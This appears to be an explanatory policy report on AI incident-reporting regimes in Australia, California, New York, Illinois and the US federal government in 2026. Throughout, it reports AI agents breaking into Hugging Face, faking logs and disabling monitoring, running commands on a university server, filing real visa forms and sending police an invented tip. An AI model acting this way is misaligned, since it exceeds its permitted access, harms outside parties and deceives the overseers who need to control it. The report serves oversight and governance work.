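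Such an offence could punish a company for not stopping its agent, even if nobody at the company wanted the break-in. It would fill a gap in the law, since OpenAI says the Medicare breach was unintentional. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language summary of ABC's reporting, reports that government sources thought it unlikely that the company had broken existing Australian law.

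The committee published its final report in late November, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the detail the committee added to its earlier advice. Evaluators inside a company would have "employee-like access" to its systems. Companies that train abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes, so Australia would not have to post its own people in San Francisco.

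The committee also recommended barring regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on other evidence. This should make companies more candid. It also makes independent evidence, such as the logs of the Medicare portal, more valuable. None of these recommendations changes the law, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

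### Letters, subpoenas and summonses

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company is free to ignore the letter. Casar could set deadlines but could not enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI replied because silence would have looked bad and because they want influence over future laws, but they did not give him the logs.

A letter from the chair of a committee or subcommittee, such as Hawley's, doesn't oblige a company to answer either, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or to testify. Committee rules determine whether the chair can issue one alone or needs colleagues to agree. Federal law also makes it a crime to lie knowingly in a committee's investigation, so a company has reason to be careful even in a voluntary reply.

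Anyone who defies a valid congressional subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt and jailed for up to a year. But the chamber first has to vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance. Either route can take months, and a Justice Department that answers to a president opposed to regulating AI may be reluctant to prosecute. State attorneys general don't depend on Congress or the Justice Department, and California's, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI by the end of September.

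Democrats will control congressional subpoenas from 3 January 2027, having won both chambers in the November midterm elections (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Casar, who sits on the House oversight committee, could then press for a subpoena for the logs that both companies withheld. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, but Blumenthal and Kim, who want much the same information, will be in the majority.

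An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and demand documents, and either house can punish a refusal as contempt. In practice, Parliament cannot enforce these powers abroad, so Altman, in California, could decline to appear without legal consequence. The committee could have summoned staff from OpenAI's Australian team, but they may know little about what happened in San Francisco and have no access to the records. Congress would face the same obstacle with a Chinese developer that had no American office.

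The penalties are also small. Under a 1987 statute, either house of the Australian parliament can fine a company at most 25,000 Australian dollars for contempt. OpenAI spends more than that every hour on its review of past incidents. Kwon flew to Sydney because OpenAI wants customers and a good reputation in Australia. The government has more to bargain with than the committee does, because it can decide which AI companies may train models or build data centres in the country, and on what terms.

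## California's incident-reporting law and its successors

OpenAI and Anthropic could leave many of Representative Casar's questions unanswered because no law required them to reply. But California has required frontier developers to report certain failures to the state since 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. It was the first American statute specifically for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, however, California officials concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

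### How the bill shrank

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, first proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047. It would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers would also have had to maintain a kill switch. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

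Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder, and legislators cut it further to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California State Assembly analysis (2025), they dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a key definition by regulation. Anthropic gave technical assistance, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

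### Who must comply, and with what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Developers must count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> exceeds the threshold, because the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

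A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each model and report incidents. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, conceal an incident and owe no fine under the act.

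Many of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
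- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and deals with models that get around oversight inside the company. Legislators let the developers decide what the framework says on each subject. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

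A large developer must follow whatever framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This makes some of a company's promises legally enforceable. The company can still rewrite them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since vague promises are hard to break.

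When a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a transparency report describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they keep internal. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was internal, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

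For frontier models that developers use internally, California relies on confidential summaries. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The public has no right to see the summaries, and the act gives the office no power to inspect the models or demand the full assessments.

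Employees can partly make up for this. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and tell anyone who uses it, each month, what they have done about the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a concern contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

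The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who comes across a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Fines could add up for a company with many separate violations, but a company that concealed a single incident would probably lose more from the bad publicity than from the fine.

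### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The table compares the four kinds of event that count as critical safety incidents with what is publicly known about the Hugging Face attack.

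| Event | What else the law requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | A catastrophe on the scale in the law's definition: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in property damage | The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but nobody has reported harm on that scale |
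| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no known death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their activity logs; the other conditions are open to argument |

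The injury requirement has odd results. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model to a server abroad, the developer would not have to report the theft under the rule on weights until someone got hurt.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was plainly right about three of the four kinds of event. The fourth, deception, is harder to dismiss because the faked logs look like an attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring.

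The attack began during a test, but the exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour here is deceiving the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would falsify records.

The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents worked together, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another company's servers. Agents that can do this and hide their tracks could plausibly do a billion dollars of damage to a different target. But these agents were trying to do well in a test, and they did limited damage. The act does not explain what "materially increased" means, so either answer is reasonable.

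Snow gave his opinion about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. His office did not change its position afterwards. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

In early October, OpenAI disclosed a stronger candidate for a reportable incident. It had discovered that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This happened in OpenAI's own use of the agents, so the exception for tests may not apply. The public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

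A mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack would have added little to what the public learned. OpenAI dates its discovery to 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to notify the state, but it announced its agents' role on 21 July. The act's form has only four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The technical report that OpenAI later published voluntarily covered much more.

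The reporting duty matters more when a company would rather stay silent, but the company itself decides whether an event meets the law's definition. The state normally hears only about events that the company thinks qualify. Members of the public, including victims such as Hugging Face, can also send in reports, but the office doesn't have to review them.

### The law's first year

The Office of Emergency Services had no official reporting system when the law took effect. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported that the office offered only contact details in early 2026, and warned companies that the act does not define "discover". That omission could matter in a case like OpenAI's in May, when one team noticed a problem and nobody escalated it. If one team's knowledge counts as discovery, the time limit for reporting could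 start before the company's leaders know about the problem.

The number of reports the office has received is not public. The first figures are due in an annual report that the office must produce from January 2027, with the incidents combined and anonymised. Legislators also lacked information in August, when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was not accusing a particular company.

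California's largest enforcement action against a frontier developer relies on laws other than SB 53. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas under SB 53 he could seek only a fine.

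*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore aims first to produce evidence. Developers design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and government checks their claims.

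Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that early decisions about whom the law covers, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports will shape California's approach for years. They also find that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one each now at the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

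SB 53 makes officials rely on developers' word much more than it helps them check it. Officials can act on a whistleblower's tip, and the Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers must also keep for five years any information they redact from published documents. But the act gives no one in the state government a right to test a model or read an agent's logs, and without doing either it is hard to know that a statement is false.

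The research organisation GovAI reached similar conclusions about incidents in a September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Its author, Zaheed Kara, points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public did not learn of the summer's incidents through them. He recommends that developers report incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses (events that created a risk of an incident without becoming one). Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation, for which developers would have to preserve specified data.

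A near-miss rule would have been most useful in May, when OpenAI's agents first crossed the company's internet boundary. No one outside the company was known to have been harmed at that point, and the attack on Hugging Face was more than six weeks away. Kara also suggests piloting a safe harbour, a promise of lenient treatment for developers that report early and candidly. Officials would need to be clear about which events developers should report, or thousands of trivial reports could make it hard to find the few that matter.

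In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That closely matches the Hugging Face attack. But the passage Engadget quotes describes a duty to monitor, and OpenAI's monitoring had already produced warnings before the attack, which the company failed to respond to effectively.

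Wiener, who was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, said his vetoed bill would have covered the attack. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". This is only partly true of the reporting threshold. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to take that up on their own initiative. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting among the recommendations that Newsom's administration published on 18 November.

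### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

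| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | California's definition | Frontier models, under a law closely aligned with the other two |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
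| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Mandatory outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

New York originally planned to cover only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Because computing tends to get cheaper, that test would have exempted increasingly powerful models.

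New York's maximum penalty is less clear than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions a cap of $1 million per violation, while AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* describes penalties of up to $3 million for later violations. Either amount is small for a company such as OpenAI or Google.

New York's choice of regulator may matter more than the size of the fine. The Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, gets a new office for frontier AI with the power to make rules. Developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight, according to MultiState. The office can work out details without waiting for legislators, which no one in California can do to the same extent. For example, it could specify how much a developer must know about an incident before the 72-hour reporting period starts.

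Illinois also allows only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Illinois act's main innovation is the yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require independent compliance audits of large frontier developers.

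A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it was supposed to do. If OpenAI's framework said that staff must escalate unauthorised activity by agents, an auditor could ask why nobody did so in May. If the framework were vague on that point, the auditor might find nothing wrong. Audits therefore improve safety most at companies that made specific promises.

With three similar laws in large states, developers have a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that releases one model across the country will find it easier to meet the strictest version of each duty everywhere than to comply with each state's law separately. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the convergence between the first two laws more important than their differences.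 Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting, according to Tam, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends this approach in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The summer's incidents support part of his case, since no legislator in 2025 could have written good rules for a swarm of 1,200 agents. They also show a weakness in defining reportable incidents mainly by injuries and deaths, because the most useful warnings may come before anyone is hurt.

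### Independent verifiers and auditors

Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that could help California check what developers tell it. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan arguing that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models and systems for safety and risk.

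The two laws seem to prepare for mandatory audits of frontier developers without yet requiring them, despite that article's headline. After signing the laws, Newsom still had a group of experts considering whether developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies and what an adequate audit would involve, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The new proposals that followed in November included mandatory outside oversight.

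Standards for auditors could be valuable even before audits become compulsory. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine, which Bauer-Kahan warned can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator that depends on a few large developers for income has a reason not to upset them. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators.

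Investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, but at OpenAI's request they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures, according to Mission Local. They could explain much of what the agents did, but they could not judge whether OpenAI's managers had acted responsibly. A company could limit a registered auditor by contract in the same way unless the state also decides what an audit must cover.

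Company auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the firms whose accounts they check also pay them. Governments still allow this, but they set accounting standards, gave auditors access to the books and made them answerable for bad work. AI auditing has no settled equivalent of accounting standards, and a general-purpose model can be used in so many ways that no audit could test them all.

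### Attempts to override the states

A national law could replace all of these state laws, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but it failed in July. That November, a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt at a ban, this time through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*.

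President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discouraged state regulation and called for a uniform national policy. Wiener objected that the federal government could not both refuse to regulate AI and tell the states not to regulate it. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he offered SB 53 as a model for a national standard.

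An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot cancel a state statute. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge to the state laws would need further agency action or a court case, and advises companies to treat the California and New York requirements as fully in force. The administration could, for example, argue in court that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, and it could win that case without a vote in Congress.

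By December 2026, Congress looked unlikely to pre-empt California's rules in the short term. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says people in Washington consider pre-emption "basically off the table" for the session that ends in early January. He also expects the next Congress to struggle to find the votes to replace the state's rules with much weaker ones, and he sees the courts as the bigger risk. Wiblin is campaigning for stricter rules in California, so he has reason to sound optimistic about their prospects.

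Some opponents of state laws want stronger federal rules. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the California Democrats who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill because federal regulation would be better. One national rule would spare developers from reporting the same incident to several states, and federal officials could combine the reports with classified information. But a weak federal law that overrode state laws would leave less binding oversight than there is now.

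California's Office of Emergency Services may formally recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version instead. If it fails to do so, it violates SB 53, so guidance that the federal government cannot enforce could become binding under state law. New York's new office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative, according to Davis Polk.

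## The White House demand for incident reports

In October 2026, Anthropic told officials that models it was testing had submitted forms to real government websites. Unlike California, the federal government had no statute requiring AI companies to report incidents. The leaders of a new White House task force nevertheless replied that companies must report them immediately and that this was "not optional". They named no law requiring this and referred instead to an agreement that President Trump had reached with AI companies, apparently the one he had signed ten days earlier.

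### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to adopt the term, and CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

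The companies agreed to four layers of control, as Crowell & Moring summarise them:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls and the monitoring.
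4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law. Under all four layers, information stays inside the company, because the auditor reports to the board. Nothing in the list requires a company to tell the government or a victim that something has gone wrong.

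The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since the law restricts agreements among competitors. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to produce a report. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Force's first case came five days after the announcement and concerned Anthropic.

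### Claude's unintended forms

After its search of transcripts from cybersecurity tests had turned up the first three break-ins, Anthropic extended it to a much wider range of cases in which Claude could have reached the internet. It published the results on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted what it had found into four kinds of behaviour:

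- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages for the model.

The Japanese ITmedia report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a tool on a university's website returned an error. The model found a script that let it download files from the server. It worked out from the code that the server would execute its input as a command, and ran its calculation there.

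Two less technical cases involved forms. An unreleased research model could not open the practice copy of a government form, so it submitted the form on the real website. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to fill in a form without sending it, but sent it because it wrongly expected another confirmation page first.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed that someone matching a supposed description had been near the crime scene, and left the name and contact fields blank. The website's spam filter caught the message before homicide investigators saw it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes a CBS News passage in which Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have "only been producing example content for the task".

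Anthropic's report does not name the agency in the best-known case, the State Department. The company said that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, but it withheld their names at their request and to protect their systems. According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a model under test had submitted 19 non-immigrant visa applications in August and one in May, through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and the official said that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

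Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, attributes all 20 applications to the model that could not open its practice form. That is plausible, but the May application came at least two months before the others and may have had a different cause.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told the authority concerned | Total delay |
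|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | More than four months |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October according to the police, 8 October according to ITmedia | 81 or 82 days |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | Between five and ten weeks |

The police criticised Anthropic for the delay. The tip was in the company's records for 72 days before the company knew about it. Anthropic then took another nine or ten days to tell the police, and ITmedia reports that it completed technical checks first. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have affected only those nine or ten days. To shorten the first 72, Anthropic would have needed to monitor its tests as they ran or read the transcripts soon afterwards. If the spam filter had not caught the tip, detectives could have had a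 false lead in their files for nearly three months.

Anthropic says that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. The State Department's account supports this claim for the visa applications. The claim is harder to accept for the university server, because there the model exploited a flaw to run its own commands on someone else's computer, as agents had done in the summer. Anthropic did not name the university, so outsiders cannot ask the university how far the model got.

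Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. ITmedia adds that access is to stay off until the company has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work.

### "Not optional"

Anthropic informed the Force on 9 October. In a statement to Axios the same day, the Force's leaders told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone its models had harmed. The call for openness with the public was in some tension with Anthropic's explanation that the organisations had asked it not to name them.

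The leaders then addressed the whole industry, writing that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy all harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards against a repeat. They called this "a critical national security obligation" and warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

Companies would have had trouble working out how to comply. The leaders addressed "SI companies", which could mean only the six signatories of the accord or every start-up that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model. Curi and colleagues took it to mean all AI companies. The statement gives no form, office or address for reports. "Immediately" could run from the event, from the first suspicious log entry or from the moment when engineers confirm what happened. For the Philadelphia tip, more than ten weeks passed between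 the event and the engineers' confirmation.

The leaders also did not define "incident". According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. On the widest reading of the statement, the companies would have had to report all of them.

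*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) made a much more specific proposal. Developers would write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model, explaining why the model is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. The developer would have 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment and would have legal authority to obtain the information it needed to find the cause. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to report the homicide tip by 29 September if its national security case had claimed that its test models would not contact outsiders.

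### An expectation or a legal duty

Federal officials can create a legal duty only through a statute, a regulation or order that a statute authorises, or a contract. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement cited the Defense Production Act, and Lutnick's order against Fable 5 cited export-control law. The Force's leaders cited the government's general responsibility for national security and a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier companies. If the memorandum was the accord, it doesn't help them much, because the accord is voluntary and none of its four layers includes reports to the government.

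The administration's behaviour over the following week also suggests that it had not imposed a duty to report. The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the members did not discuss new laws or rules. On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance on incidents and called it voluntary. On 17 October, Clayton gave the visa case as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, MeriTalk reported. The Force would have had no reason to consider them if the statement of 9 October had already made reporting mandatory.

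Ignoring the expectation the Force had announced would therefore not in itself break federal law, though other laws might still require a developer to report an incident. Some companies must report cybersecurity incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and several states have their own reporting laws.

Companies still have reason to meet the expectation because of the officials behind it. Ferguson's commission can compel companies to hand over documents. Michael's department is a large customer and has already shown how it may treat a supplier it distrusts. Anthropic has a further reason to cooperate, because its promises to Lutnick over Fable 5 included reporting malicious activity. An agent's mistake with a form probably doesn't count as malicious activity, but a cautious company would report it anyway.

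The Force's leaders described the use of government systems as "fraudulent". Fraud usually requires intent to deceive, and Anthropic says the submissions were unintended. Clayton later said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", a standard that does not depend on intent. He also described the government as "the cop on the beat", but that comparison holds only if the government can identify the law that a developer has broken.

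### The guidance on control incidents

The guidance of 16 October supplied some of the definitions that the Force had left out. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

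The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its ability to oversee the agents. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The agencies also include near misses if the risk of a control incident was foreseeable or imminent.

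"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys a malicious command hidden on a web page, the agencies treat it as instructed, so its actions would not count as a control incident. The same reasoning would exclude most jailbreaks, including the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5.

The agencies define a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, which is the AI system. A control incident may have nothing to do with computer security, as with the agencies' examples of agents that make unauthorised payments or move machinery in ways they should not. One event can be both, as when Mythos Preview exceeded its task and compromised someone else's computer by running commands on the university's server.

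Several of the practices match failures from the summer. OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and the agencies advise operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels. UK AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and the agencies advise operators to state the limits of each task clearly. They also recommend allowing agents to reach only approved websites, through a monitored gateway, and say operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the advice on preparation amounts to assuming that the agent will find the gap.

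Operators can detect trouble by placing "canaries" in a system, pieces of bait that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights and the environment it was running in, as far as investigators need them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The environment matters because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its instructions and the websites it could reach. Hoefer adds that operators should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report. OpenAI's agents tried to alter logs during the Hugging Face attack, so ordinary logs may not be enough.

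Under the guidance, companies should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and are invited to share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA. They should also coordinate with affected parties and, where appropriate, publish details as early as feasible. The Force's leaders had told companies to disclose "immediately", so a company could follow the guidance and still disclose too late for them.

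### Was the visa case a control incident?

If the model did what Hoefer describes, the visa applications fit most of the agencies' definition.

| Part of the definition | The visa applications |
|---|---|
| An agent took the action | Yes. The model found the real form and submitted it |
| Neither the operator nor an attacker directed it | Yes, on Anthropic's account. The task was to complete a practice copy |
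| The action compromised an explicit or implicit limit | Yes. An operator that supplies a practice copy implies that the real form is off limits |
| The action was significant | Uncertain. Twenty applications reached a government system, but they were incomplete and the department processed none |

The agencies do not explain what makes an action "significant". They list severity scores as a subject for future work and advise organisations to set their own criteria in the meantime. Anthropic could reasonably call the visa case minor because it did no lasting damage, while the State Department could reasonably call it significant because a model had put false applications into a system used to decide who may enter the country.

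If the applications were not significant enough to count as a control incident, they were probably a near miss, because a model that sends incomplete forms to the wrong website might easily send complete ones. The guidance invites companies to report both, so the classification makes little difference for now. It would matter a great deal if a law required companies to report only control incidents.

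The definition of a control incident does not depend on why the agent acted. Haiku 4.5 broke an instruction because it misunderstood how a form worked, while the research model looked for a way around an obstacle. Both can count as control incidents, but the second is more worrying, since better instructions might have prevented the first. A report that recorded only the outcome would omit this difference.

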